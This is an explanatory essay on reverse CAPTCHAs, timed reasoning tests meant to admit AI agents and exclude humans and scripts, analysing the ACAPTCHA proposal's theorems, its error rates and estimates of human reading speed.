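# Timed tests that admit AI agents and keep humans out

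## What a timed test for AI agents decides

A reverse CAPTCHA is a test that AI systems should pass and people should fail. It is named after the ordinary CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. An online service can use a reverse CAPTCHA to admit AI agents and refuse humans. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that reads, reasons, remembers and takes actions such as web requests. The service, called the verifier, sets a short reasoning task and grants access only if a correct answer arrives before the deadline. The person or program seeking access is the applicant, and the deadline for one round is the time budget, written τ.

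### The ordinary CAPTCHA and its decline

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) presented the idea to cryptographers. It defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot. One motivating case was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

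The formal version defines an applicant's success as the probability that the verifier accepts it. At least a fraction α of the human population must have success greater than β, and any program with success greater than η must also give a solution to some problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The attacker may know exactly how the test works, except for the verifier's random choices in each run. The definition doesn't limit how long a person may take, although von Ahn and colleagues said that a slow CAPTCHA would probably be useless in practice. They also said that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

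Programs built to solve CAPTCHAs did well at them before general-purpose agents did. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites a 2023 comparison by Searles and colleagues, which found that on the puzzle types with comparable data, bots were right 85 to 100% of the time and people 50 to 85%. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose agents on 20 modern types, and the best agent scored 40.0% while people scored 93.3%. Within a year, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models scored 100% on an animal-selection puzzle and 80 to 90% on "Bingo", where the solver has to find the swap that completes a row.

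*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more detailed measurement of eight models on ten families of interactive CAPTCHA. Four of the models transcribed distorted text without error, and the best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all ten families. It averaged 62% on harder variants of five families. In another version, a right answer counted only if the model's clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average on that version, 45%. Liu and colleagues found something similar with 27 puzzle families designed against agents. People solved nearly all of the puzzles, while the models scored in single digits. In one jigsaw-like puzzle, the agent pressed Submit without dragging any pieces.

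A newer model, GPT-6, has since gone further, passing all 48 levels of a web game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, 爱范儿 reported in September 2026. One level requires drawing a perfect freehand circle and another requires parking a car. Still, the benchmarks agree that agents have had trouble handling the page, such as dragging to the right spot, clicking icons in order and keeping track of a changing board. They have far less trouble with reading. A test that aims to let agents in should therefore consist of reading and reasoning, and should not require a mouse.

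### Turning the test round

Alan Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator has to tell a machine from a person by questions alone. He also considered the reverse case, and observed that a man pretending to be the machine would do badly because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal proposal based on this asymmetry. The paper uses the term "asymmetric hardness" for tasks being easy for one kind of applicant and hard for another. A CAPTCHA needs tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. As AI has improved, many of those tasks have become easy for it, and other tasks have become easy for AI but remain hard for humans. A website screening for humans could never use those other tasks because they would shut out its customers.

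"Hard for humans" here means that a person can't finish the task before the deadline. Someone given a page of text and a question about it will probably answer correctly after a few minutes, but she can't do it in fifteen seconds. The time limit, which von Ahn and colleagues left out of their definition, is therefore the part of the test that keeps people out.

*Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is an early measurement of both asymmetries, made with the usual aim of catching bots. The researchers wanted a single question that would expose a chatbot posing as a customer, and they tried some questions meant to be hard for models and others meant to be hard for humans. Those meant to be hard for models included four kinds of task: counting a letter in a string, respelling a word under a substitution rule, counting islands on a small grid, and recognising pictures made of text characters.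 Ten volunteers scored between 94 and 100% on these, while GPT-4, answering directly, never exceeded 25%. But the human advantage was already fragile, because GPT-4 scored 100% on four of the seven tasks when told to write Python code.

The other questions were meant to be hard for people. Volunteers had to recall long lists and obscure facts (the weight in grams of the world's heaviest lemon, for instance) or multiply two four-digit numbers. Wang and colleagues gave them ten seconds per question so that nobody could search the web or use a calculator. The volunteers scored 6% on memory and 2% on multiplication, while the models scored between 93 and 100%.

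The gap is very large, though the 2% probably overstates it. The marking rule accepted any product within 10% of the true value. Someone who rounds 3,412 × 7,685 to 3,000 × 8,000 gets 24 million, about 8% too low, and passes. The volunteers often said they didn't know, which is natural for people with no reason to pose as machines. An impostor who had practised rounding would do better.

Multiplication has a second weakness as an entrance test for agents: a pocket calculator passes it.

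### Three kinds of applicant, two filters

An ordinary CAPTCHA separates humans from machines. A service that wants AI agents also has to distinguish them from scripts, which are programs that follow fixed rules and have no general reasoning. A script can send web requests and store the responses, and it is faster than any language model, but it can't understand a paragraph that its programmer did not foresee.

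The verifier therefore needs both a reasoning task and a time limit. The reasoning task keeps out scripts, but humans can solve it too unless the time limit is too short for them. A test that relies on speed alone detects automation of any kind. Xu and colleagues make this complaint about several earlier reverse CAPTCHAs, whose tasks (computing a hash, decoding a string) a ten-line program can perform.

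Some sites are now meant only for agents. Moltbook is a social network where agents post and vote, and on ClawTasks agents hire other agents and pay them in cryptocurrency. When Xu and colleagues wrote, neither site checked whether its users were agents. A person posing as an agent could deal with the others as a trusted peer, disrupt the way they hand tasks to each other, or feed them false information.

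A password, key or signed certificate shows only that the applicant holds a credential issued earlier. An operator can give identical credentials to an employee, a script and an agent, and the service can't distinguish them. A timed test needs no prior registration and checks only whether the applicant is an agent or a human. It doesn't show who runs the agent or what the agent is for, so a capable agent with hostile instructions passes like any other. The case for such a test is strongest where the harm comes from humans posing as agents. It is weaker where the main concern is spam or fraud, since agents can produce both.

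### A worked example

Suppose a verifier sends a 300-word account of a factory fault that includes eight batch codes. The account first attributes the fault to one batch, and later mentions that a night-shift worker had swapped the labels on two pallets. The question is which batch to recall, and the time limit τ is 20 seconds.

People read silently at about 238 words a minute, a figure Xu and colleagues take from reading research. At that speed, someone working without a model's help would need 76 seconds just to read the text. To finish it within 20 seconds, they would have to read 900 words a minute, which would leave no time to think or type.

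According to the same paper, a language model reads a text of this length in under a second and then writes 50 to 200 tokens a second (a token is about three quarters of an English word). If the agent writes 200 tokens, including its reasoning and answer, it needs one to four seconds, plus any network delay. A script replies almost instantly and can pick out the eight codes by their format, but it has no rule for choosing among them.

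| Applicant | Answer | Time (illustrative) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | Correct | Over 76 s | Rejected |
| Script | A guess among eight codes | Under 1 s | Rejected 7 times in 8 |
| AI agent | Correct | About 5 s | Accepted |
| AI agent that deliberates at length | Correct | 35 s | Rejected |

The script's result depends partly on luck, and the human's could too. If she gives up on reading and types the first code she sees, she will be right one time in eight. The last row shows a different kind of failure, because the verifier rejected the kind of applicant it was meant to admit.

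### The two errors

False acceptance means admitting a human or a script. False rejection means refusing a capable agent. If ε is the largest probability of false acceptance that the verifier will tolerate, and δ the largest probability of false rejection, the test should satisfy

- Pr[accept] ≤ ε for every human and every script,
- Pr[accept] ≥ 1 − δ for every capable agent.

An agent can fail to meet δ by answering wrongly or late, and lateness is a practical problem even for strong models. The vendor Roundtable tested three models on Google's image CAPTCHA, and its *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did significantly worse because its long reasoning repeatedly ran into the time limit. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of a more recent case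 in which a powerful Claude model had to pick the odd shape out of a set and went over the same images until the challenge expired. These were image puzzles meant to keep programs out, so the rates are weak evidence of how models would do on a reading task. But in a reading task too, a model that keeps rechecking its answer can run out of time where a weaker, faster model would finish.

Repeating the test can reduce both errors, up to a point. On the factory question, a guesser succeeds with probability 1/8. If a capable agent succeeds with probability 0.95, a single round falsely accepts the guesser 12.5% of the time and falsely rejects the agent 5% of the time. If the verifier sets three fresh rounds and requires all three, false acceptance falls to 0.2%, but false rejection rises to about 14%. If it requires only two out of three, false acceptance is 4.3% and false rejection is 0.7%, both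 lower than with one round.

Von Ahn and colleagues proved for ordinary CAPTCHAs that repeating a test enough times can widen any gap between two groups' success rates to within any chosen ε of 1, provided that the pass mark lies between the two rates. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as ln(1/ε)/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of the group to admit and η that of the group to refuse. This assumes that the rounds are independent, so repetition doesn't help an agent that is always five seconds too slow.

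The two errors correspond to two properties of interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, exchanges messages with another, the verifier, to try to convince it that a claim is true. The proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true claim almost always succeeds, and sound if a prover with a false claim almost never does, whatever it tries. Here the applicant is the prover and the claim is "I am a capable AI agent". False rejection is a failure of completeness, and its probability δ is the completeness error. False acceptance is a failure of soundness, and its probability ε is the soundness error.

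The comparison makes the timed test look slightly stronger than it is. In a classical interactive proof, soundness is a theorem about every possible cheating prover. A timed test has to assume that people can't read and answer within τ, and that scripts can't do the reasoning. The first assumption can be checked by measurement, but the second is harder to justify. Von Ahn and colleagues noted of their own test that nobody can prove that programs in general will fail something a human can pass, since the human brain, viewed mechanically, is itself a program that passes. The difficulty is even clearer with AI agents, because they are programs that the test is meant to admit. Any claim that "scripts fail" therefore depends on how one distinguishes between programs.

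## The formal definition and its two theorems

Xu and colleagues describe every applicant by three scores, ⟨x, r, s⟩, each either 0 or 1. Here x (action) is 1 if the applicant can act in the setting the verifier has chosen, for example by sending web requests. The score r (reasoning) is 1 if it can reason about information it has just received, and s (memory) is 1 if it can keep information from one round of the test to the next. An ability counts only if the applicant can use it within the time budget τ.

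An AI agent is any applicant that scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩, and a script lacks at least one of the three capabilities. Humans can act, reason and remember, but they score ⟨0, 0, 0⟩ because they can't read, understand, decide and type before the deadline τ, and completing only some of these steps earns no credit. The same person would score ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ and count as an agent if τ were ten minutes, while even the strongest language model would score ⟨0, 0, 0⟩ if it were a hundredth of a second.

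The definition ignores an applicant's internal workings because a verifier on the open internet can't inspect them. A script counts as an agent once its programmer adds the missing capabilities. A program that only forwards questions to a language model and returns the text has r = 1 but x = 0, since it can't carry out actions itself.

One difficulty is that the score r must be 0 or 1, while performance comes in degrees. Suppose a program reasons correctly about four stories in five. If it gets r = 1, its failures count as false rejections, and if it gets r = 0, its successes count as false acceptances. The error rates therefore depend on how well a program must perform to get r = 1.

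### What the task has to require

A task that checks all three capabilities must be impossible to solve without them. Xu and colleagues split this into three definitions:

- A task is *action-necessary* if a correct solution requires acting in the chosen setting.
- It is *reasoning-necessary* if nobody can solve it without general reasoning, for example understanding a text, making a plan or drawing an inference.
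- It is *memory-necessary* if a correct solution requires information from earlier rounds.

The factory story can illustrate all of them. The applicant needs action to fetch the text and submit the batch code by web request, and reasoning to work out what the swapped labels imply. It would also need memory to answer a follow-up question about who signed off "the batch you identified earlier", if the question didn't repeat the code. Xu and colleagues' test does this over three rounds.

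No single task can cover every kind of action, reasoning and memory, so the test uses one narrow form of each: web requests, reading comprehension and recall across rounds. These narrow forms are called projections. An applicant that passes has shown that it is an agent with respect to these projections, but it may still be unable to control a robot or prove a theorem.

The word "requires" is also slightly too strong, because a lucky guess at the batch code takes no reasoning. The soundness error ε can't be lower than the chance of such a guess.

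### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an adversary, who tries to beat it. Here, the verifier is the challenger and the applicant is the adversary.

1. The verifier draws a fresh task and fixes τ.
2. It presents the task to the applicant in the chosen setting.
3. It accepts if the applicant produces the correct solution within τ, and otherwise rejects.

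An applicant's "advantage" is its probability of winning, averaged over the verifier's choice of task and any random choices the applicant makes. Xu and colleagues call the test (τ, ε)-secure if every applicant that lacks at least one capability has an advantage of at most ε. The definition doesn't cover applicants that score ⟨1, 1, 1⟩, so a hostile but capable agent that gets in has not broken the test.

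### The soundness theorem

The first theorem is about false acceptance and needs one assumption. In the statements of both the assumption and the theorem, A is any applicant that does not score ⟨1, 1, 1⟩.

- Assumption: Pr[A solves the task within τ] ≤ ε.
- Conclusion: Pr[the verifier accepts A] ≤ ε.

Under the game's rules, the verifier accepts A exactly when A solves the task within τ, so the two lines describe the same event.

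The proof has the form of a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that experts think is hard. Xu and colleagues imagine a go-between that receives a task, hands it to the applicant and passes back the applicant's answer. If the applicant wins the game, the go-between has solved the task, which by assumption rarely happens. But the go-between changes nothing, so one could remove it and apply the assumption directly to the applicant. The theorem is correct, but anyone who doubts that the test keeps out scripts has just as much reason to doubt the assumption.

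Cryptographers have long worried about this kind of circularity. In Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Alice shows her colleague Bob a new digital signature scheme. When Bob asks what it rests on, Alice answers that an attacker who has seen many signed messages will still find it hard to forge a new one. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming "this signature scheme is secure". The governing principle of Goldwasser and Kalai's *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015) is that hardness assumptions should be independent of the constructions that rely on them. The assumption about AI agents does not meet that standard, because the three scores, the time budget and the task all come from the test itself.

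### What the 2003 CAPTCHA assumed

The ordinary CAPTCHA also rests on an unproven assumption. Von Ahn and colleagues assumed that their AI problems were hard because existing programs had failed to solve them and AI researchers agreed that they were hard.

One of their two theorems is also almost immediate. In the test they called PIX, the verifier distorts a picture, sends it with a list of labels and starts a timer, and the applicant has to choose the right label. One version showed a distorted animal and offered twenty possibilities. The theorem is that PIX is a valid CAPTCHA if people can label such pictures and doing so is a hard problem for programs. Here too, the test is the hard problem with a time limit. PIX was the practical design, already in use at Yahoo! and Hotmail, so it would be unfair to fault the newer paper merely for having a short proof.

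Their other test, MATCHA, involved a real reduction. The verifier shows one ordinary image and one distorted image, and the applicant has to say whether they have the same original. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that a program good at this could be turned to a different job, which is to find the original of a distorted image in a whole database. The method is to compare the distorted image with every entry, collect the ones that the program calls a match, and choose among them at random. With N images and a success rate of η on MATCHA, this finds the original with probability at least

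η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

For a database of 1,000 images, a program that passes MATCHA 99.9% of the time would find the original at least 33% of the time. At a 90% pass rate, the guarantee drops to about 0.45%, which is not much better than guessing. The bound is weak except for nearly perfect programs, but it connects two different abilities, so the theorem adds something to the assumption.

The more important difference is in the assumptions themselves. The 2003 assumption was informative because people outside the project could find out that it was false. Reading distorted text was an open problem in machine vision before anybody used it to protect a website. Researchers wanted to solve it for their own reasons, so their failure was some evidence that it was hard. Success was also easy to recognise, and it came quickly. Von Ahn and colleagues reported in the same paper that Greg Mori and Jitendra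 Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo!'s CAPTCHA about 80% of the time, and they regarded it as progress in text recognition generally. Over two decades later, Liu and colleagues showed in the same way that newer puzzles no longer stopped the leading models.

### Could anyone refute the new assumption?

Naor proposed sorting assumptions by how easily someone could refute them through a public challenge. The assumption that factoring is hard does well because anyone who factors the large numbers published as a challenge can post the factors for others to check by multiplying. The assumption also covers a clearly defined set of solvers, namely all algorithms that run for at most a stated time.

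Assumptions about what an algorithm must "know" are at the other end. One of Naor's examples is the assumption that nobody can produce a certain pair of numbers without knowing a secret exponent that links them. An algorithm that produces such pairs does little to refute the assumption, because it may know the exponent in a form nobody has managed to extract.

The assumption about agents has a similar problem. If a programmer published a few thousand lines of ordinary code, with no language model, that passed the test 95% of the time, one could say that a script had solved the task and refuted the assumption, or that the code evidently reasons well enough to be an agent. The definition favours the second answer because it ignores how applicants work inside. Xu and colleagues also apply it to a person who passes with the help of software, and count that combination as capable. If passing the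 test is what makes something an agent, no applicant that passes reliably can count against the assumption.

Alternatively, one could define "reasoning" independently of passing. The assumption could then be false, which is an improvement, but one would need another way to recognise reasoning. The paper seems to rely on both meanings. It classifies applicants purely by performance, but its evaluation treats scripts as excluded "by architectural construction" and doesn't run any.

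Under the separate meaning, the assumption has at least one clear counterexample. A script with a stolen list of questions and answers passes without reasoning whenever the list covers the task. The assumption can therefore hold only for tasks the applicant has not seen. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out this weakness by definition. Under their definition, a test that drew its questions from a secret book could not be a CAPTCHA, because anyone with the book would pass without advancing AI. Xu and colleagues draw on stored stories and advise operators to retire any story that becomes known.

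The assumption would be easier to test as two separate claims, one about humans and one about scripts. Researchers could test the first by paying volunteers to try to beat the clock. Testing the second requires a limit on scripts that an observer can check without running the test, such as "no trained language model" or "a program smaller than one megabyte". A verifier could then publish its method of writing stories and offer a prize for any program within the limit that passes on new stories. Marking the answers would be easy, but somebody would also have to inspect the winning program, which makes this challenge less convenient than factoring.

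*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) has the opposite purpose and is more open about its assumption. It proposes short timed tasks that people should pass and machines should fail, repeated for as long as an account stays active. A single property bounds both error rates. Within a fixed response window, an honest human succeeds with probability at least some stated value, and any feasible automated solver succeeds with probability at most another. The paper calls this an explicit modelling assumption and reports a small trial of it. Thirty people did 20 tasks from each of four families, with countdowns of 5 to 30 seconds, and succeeded 85 to 100% of the time, depending on the family. The publicly available models tested reached 18% at best. The paper describes these results as illustrative, which seems right for a study of this size.

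Their theorem concerns the labour needed to run fake accounts, not the pass rates. If one person can solve at most four tasks in each period, then 1,000 fake accounts need at least 250 people. The proof assumes that the contribution of machines is negligible. At the measured pass rate of 18%, however, software alone would keep about 180 of those accounts active with one attempt each. This flaw is visible only because Maleki and colleagues stated the assumption as a number and measured it.

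### Completeness and the meaning of false rejection

The second theorem is about false rejection. Any applicant that scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ passes with probability at least 1 − δ, where

δ ≤ δ_hard + δ_latency.

The term δ_hard is the probability that a capable agent gets the answer wrong, perhaps because it misread the story or the question was ambiguous. The term δ_latency is the probability that a capable agent takes longer than τ, for instance because the model's servers or the network were slow.

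The sum of the two terms is an upper bound on the failure rate because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. An agent that is wrong 4% of the time and late 6% of the time fails at most 10% of the time. The true figure could be as low as 6% if every wrong answer is also late, which might happen when difficult questions cause both problems. Neither term has to be small, and Xu and colleagues leave operators to measure both.

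The rest of the proof follows from the definition. For an applicant, having all three capabilities means being able to handle the matching parts of the task within τ, so δ only has to account for occasional failures.

The formal definition awkwardly excludes slow agents. Suppose that τ is 15 seconds and an agent answers every question correctly in 20 seconds. It can't do the task within τ, so it doesn't score ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ and isn't formally an agent. Refusing it is therefore not a false rejection, and under the soundness theorem the verifier is supposed to refuse it. Yet when Xu and colleagues discuss the limitations of their test, they describe legitimate agents that miss the deadline because they run on smaller models or slower services, and they call those refusals false negatives. They are using the term in its ordinary sense, which conflicts with the formal one.

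The two meanings can even give results that move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a service would like to admit 1,000 agents, all of which answer correctly. Of these, 700 always take about 5 seconds. Another 200 take between 9 and 16 seconds, depending on server load, and exceed 15 seconds one time in ten. The last 100 always take 20 seconds. If each agent applies once, the expected results are as follows.

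| Time budget τ | Wanted agents refused | False rejections under the formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| 8 s | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0 of 700 (0%) |

Tightening the deadline more than doubles the number of wanted agents that the service turns away. But the formal error rate falls to zero, because it doesn't count agents that the new deadline excludes.

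People who test fingerprint scanners and similar devices have dealt with the same problem. A scanner can't enrol some people at all, perhaps because their fingerprints are too worn. If a tester leaves them out, the scanner will look more reliable than it is. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, define the false reject rate as the share of truthful identity claims that the system wrongly denies. They also want testers to measure failures to enrol across the whole test population. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), lists a failure-to-enrol rate, a false reject rate and a generalized false reject rate, which combines the two kinds of failure. With the 15-second deadline above, the agents that are always too slow correspond to the people who can't enrol. They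 make up 10% of all agents. The service also turns away 2.2% of the other 90%, which is about 2% of the total, so it turns away 12% overall.

An operator needs to know how many of the agents it wants to admit the test will reject. To measure this, it has to decide which agents it wants before choosing τ, and keep the slow ones in the count whatever value it chooses. The published trial doesn't measure this because it tested only one agent, which met the deadline in 18 of 20 sessions but did not always answer correctly.

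### Three criteria for a suitable task

The theorems depend heavily on the task, so the choice of task matters more than the proofs. Xu and colleagues set three criteria for choosing it.

The first is *modelable hardness*. A test designer should be able to calculate the minimum time people need and set the deadline below it. General knowledge questions fail because the time depends on what each person knows, and complex mathematics fails because some people are much better at it than others. Reading does well because psychologists have measured reading speeds for decades.

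This criterion also gives the verifier a way to adjust the test's difficulty, which ordinary CAPTCHAs lacked. If cryptographers fear that an attacker can factor a 1,024-bit number, they can switch to 2,048 bits. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that hard AI problems have no such setting, and suggested repeating the test instead. The verifier can make a reading test harder for people by lengthening the text, since a text twice as long takes about twice as long to read. A longer text is not necessarily harder for scripts, because it may be just as easy to search for keywords.

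The second criterion is *reasoning necessity*: the task must be hard because it requires comprehension or inference. This rules out pure computation, such as hashing or listing prime numbers. The paper acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out which tasks need a language model and which a fixed procedure could do. It argues that understanding unfamiliar text is a good candidate for a task that needs a language model, since no fixed program is known to do it in general.

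The third criterion is *practical deployability*, which means that software can generate the tasks and adjust their difficulty. Handmade logic puzzles fail because a busy service would run out of them. Von Ahn and colleagues had a similar requirement in 2003, and it was one reason they had no CAPTCHA based on understanding text. Programs were about as good at writing text as at understanding it, so a program that could produce suitable questions could probably answer them too. This is an advantage for a reverse CAPTCHA, because a language model can write the stories and the service wants to admit other language models that can solve them.

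## How long an unaided person needs

A deadline keeps people out only if even the fastest of them can't answer in time. Xu and colleagues estimate how long people need by adding up three steps that a person has to take one after another, namely reading the text, deciding on an answer and typing it. For a text of L tokens and an answer of A tokens, their formula is

T_human ≥ L/R_read + T_decide + A/R_type.

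The reading speed R_read is about 5 tokens a second, the decision time T_decide is 0.35 seconds, and the typing speed R_type is about 0.9 tokens a second. The formula gives a minimum because it includes no time for understanding the text, rereading parts of it or working out what it implies.

The texts in the published trial averaged 682 tokens, or about 510 words, and the longest answers had 10 tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

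682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds.

A person would need at least 148 seconds per round, or 444 seconds for a session of three rounds. The trial allowed 15 seconds per round. Reading makes up 92% of the 148 seconds, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how fast people read and how much of the text they have to read.

### Where the three constants come from

The reading speed is based on the 238 words a minute used in the factory example, the average in a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. According to the website Education Progress, the review covered 190 studies, and most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that Brysbaert thought even 300 was an unrealistic target for most people.

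At three quarters of a word per token, 238 words a minute is 5.3 tokens a second. Xu and colleagues round this down to 5, which adds about seven seconds to the time for a 682-token text. The larger problem is that 238 is an average, and a lower bound has to hold for the fastest person who might apply. Someone who reads 300 words a minute would finish the same text in 102 seconds instead of 136.

Still, a person who reads every word is unlikely to meet a 15-second deadline. Education Progress also cites a laboratory ceiling of about 800 words a minute. At that speed, the average text would take 38 seconds and the shortest one in the trial, at 352 tokens, 20 seconds.

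The source given for the decision time is *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994), which reviews experiments where people do two easy tasks at nearly the same moment. People respond late to the second task because they have trouble choosing two actions at once. Someone answering a single question is doing only one task, so the constant applies only loosely. But it makes up only 0.25% of the total, so a better number would barely change the total.

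For typing, Xu and colleagues cite *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), an online study in which about 169,000 volunteers copied 15 sentences each. The volunteers averaged 52 words a minute, counting any five characters as a word. The fastest tenth exceeded about 78, and the very fastest reached 120 or more.

The formula's 0.9 tokens a second corresponds to 40 words a minute, which Xu and colleagues call expert typing. The average in the study they cite is faster, though its volunteers were probably better typists than the general public, since they came from a typing-test website and 72% had taken a typing course. But an impostor could also be a good typist, or could copy the answer from the text and paste it.

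The typing term is also too large because the trial limited answers to 20 characters. The average volunteer would type that many in under five seconds, while the formula allows 11 seconds for a ten-token answer. The difference is a small part of the 148-second total, but it would matter a good deal to someone trying to finish in 15 seconds.

### The simulated attempts

Xu and colleagues did not test any people. They simulated 500 hypothetical attempts on a computer, drawing the inputs for each one at random:

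- The text had between 352 and 1,124 tokens, with every length equally likely.
- The reading speed averaged 3.3 tokens a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and always stayed between 2.5 and 5.
- Deciding took between 1.5 and 3 seconds.
- Rereading and refreshing one's memory took between 5 and 20 seconds.

Typing time came on top of these. The median simulated attempt took about 250 seconds, and the fastest ones took around 100.

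The median can be calculated almost directly from the inputs. A text of medium length has 738 tokens, which takes 224 seconds at 3.3 tokens a second. Adding the middle values for deciding and rereading, and 11 seconds for typing, brings the total to about 250 seconds. The simulation shows how much the times would vary if the assumptions were right, but it is not evidence that they are.

The assumed maximum reading speed of 5 tokens a second is hard to defend. It equals 225 words a minute, so every simulated person reads more slowly than Brysbaert's average adult. Xu and colleagues chose lower speeds because technical prose takes longer to understand, and there is some support for this. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students read short clinical texts for comprehension at an average of 202 words a minute. But the standard deviation was 75,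 so many of them probably read faster than 225.

The paper calls its result a "strict lower bound" on human time, but it lists the lack of a human trial as a limitation and says that real performance may differ from the prediction.

### Searching the text instead of reading it

The formula assumes that a person reads every word. But the test gives the question with the text, so a person can read the question first and then look for the answer.

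People read much faster when they don't need everything in a text. Ronald Carver, an educational psychologist whose work Xu and colleagues cite for the limits of comprehension, estimated that people typically memorise at 138 words a minute, study at 200, skim at 450 and scan, as they do with a dictionary, at 600. The medical students averaged 471 words a minute when they read only for the gist, which is close to his figure for skimming.

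People understand less when they read faster. In Strukelj and Niehorster's *One page of text* (2018), comprehension scores fell when people skimmed single pages. Carver tested people with a reputation for speed reading, and none reached 75% comprehension at more than 600 words a minute, according to Gizmodo's *Is it really possible to learn to speed read*.

But those results concern people who wanted to understand a text in general, and an impostor needs only one answer. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a closer comparison. Participants saw a question, read a passage of 117 to 456 words while a camera tracked their eyes, then chose among four answers. A correct answer earned a bonus that shrank the longer they took.

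Twenty native English speakers read at an average of 506 words a minute under these conditions, more than twice Brysbaert's average. Chinese students reading the same passages in English averaged 298. In a further experiment, another group of Chinese students read the passages before they knew the questions and averaged 225. Knowing the question seems to have made the students about a third faster. The native speakers had no such comparison group, so it is unclear how much of their speed came from knowing the question.

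Practice with one type of question may also help. Chinese students who answered questions in blocks of a single type, such as questions about causes, averaged 457 words a minute. An impostor who had seen many of a verifier's questions might improve in the same way.

These readers did more than match keywords. Zou and colleagues found that a program that picked the answer whose words best matched the passage scored between 25 and 28%, about the 25% expected by chance. The students in the blocked experiment scored 78%, and the native speakers did about as well. Eye tracking showed that readers spent more time on the line most relevant to the question and went back to relevant words more often, which suggests how they managed it.

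With these speeds, the formula gives about 29 seconds for the shortest text in the trial (352 tokens, or 264 words) and a two-token answer. Scanning at 600 words a minute takes 26.4 seconds, deciding takes 0.35 and typing takes 2.2. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and speeds.

| Length of text | Every word, 5 tokens/s | Led by the question, 506 words/min | Scanning, 600 words/min |
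|---|---|---|---|
| 352 tokens (shortest) | 73 s | 34 s | 29 s |
| 682 tokens (average) | 139 s | 63 s | 54 s |
| 1,124 tokens (longest) | 227 s | 103 s | 87 s |

All of these times are longer than the 15-second deadline that Xu and colleagues used. But they also treat deadlines of up to 89 seconds as workable, and a person who could scan at 600 words a minute would finish within 89 seconds even on the longest text. The 148 seconds is therefore a reasonable estimate for an average adult who reads an average text from beginning to end, not a strict lower bound.

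The faster times are optimistic in some respects. They leave out reading the question, which might take six seconds if it has 25 words. Scanning at 600 words a minute also works best when people know which word they are looking for. Xu and colleagues designed their texts to defeat scanning, by scattering the relevant facts over several paragraphs and including early conclusions that later turn out to be wrong. A hurried reader would make more mistakes on these texts than on the school exam passages that Zou and colleagues used.

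A person who made errors fairly often would still have a real chance of passing. If the students guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 78% on four-option questions means they knew it about 71% of the time. Someone who knew the answer as often on Xu and colleagues' texts, and had enough time, would pass all three rounds in about 35% of sessions.

A person can also stop as soon as she finds the answer, which the table doesn't account for. Xu and colleagues print a sample text about five enzymes and ask which one had a deviation that persisted when the test was repeated. The sentence with the answer ends about 115 words into the text. Reading the question at average speed takes six seconds, scanning to the end of that sentence takes between 11 and 12, and deciding and typing the four-character answer takes under two, for a total of just under 20 seconds.

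That is only five seconds over the deadline, and a slightly faster reader who skipped the introduction might make it. She would have to trust the sentence without checking the two enzymes that come after it, and then do equally well in two more rounds. Other questions are harder to shortcut. One about the same text asks for the enzyme's alert level, which appears in a later section that doesn't name the enzyme. Still, the example shows that a verifier can't rely on text length alone, because the distance to the decisive passage also matters. A test designer could measure that distance for every question in advance.

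### Guessing without finishing

Someone who can't finish in time can still guess. In the enzyme example, fifteen seconds is enough to read the question, spot the five names and type one of them. If each round offers five candidates and the person picks at random, the probability of three correct guesses in a row is

(1/5)³ = 1/125 = 0.8%.

This is a rough figure, because the questions vary. Xu and colleagues' instructions for writing the texts require each part to have at least one question about a name, one about a number and one about a label. A label may have only two or three plausible values, while a number may have many.

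A person who runs out of time to read everything can still improve their odds by ruling out some candidates before guessing. Guessing blindly among five candidates in all three rounds gives a (1/5)³, or 0.8%, chance of passing. Ruling out two candidates in every round raises this to (1/3)³, or 3.7%, and ruling out three raises it to (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

The test also helps the guesser slightly, because the verifier ends a session at the first wrong answer. Anyone who reaches the second round therefore knows her first guess was right and can use it to interpret the second text, which refers to the first answer without repeating it.

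Repeated attempts are a bigger concern. At 0.8% per session, someone who tries 100 times has a 55% chance of getting in at least once. An operator can prevent this by limiting attempts, but only if it can recognise returning applicants.

### What happened when people tried a test made for agents

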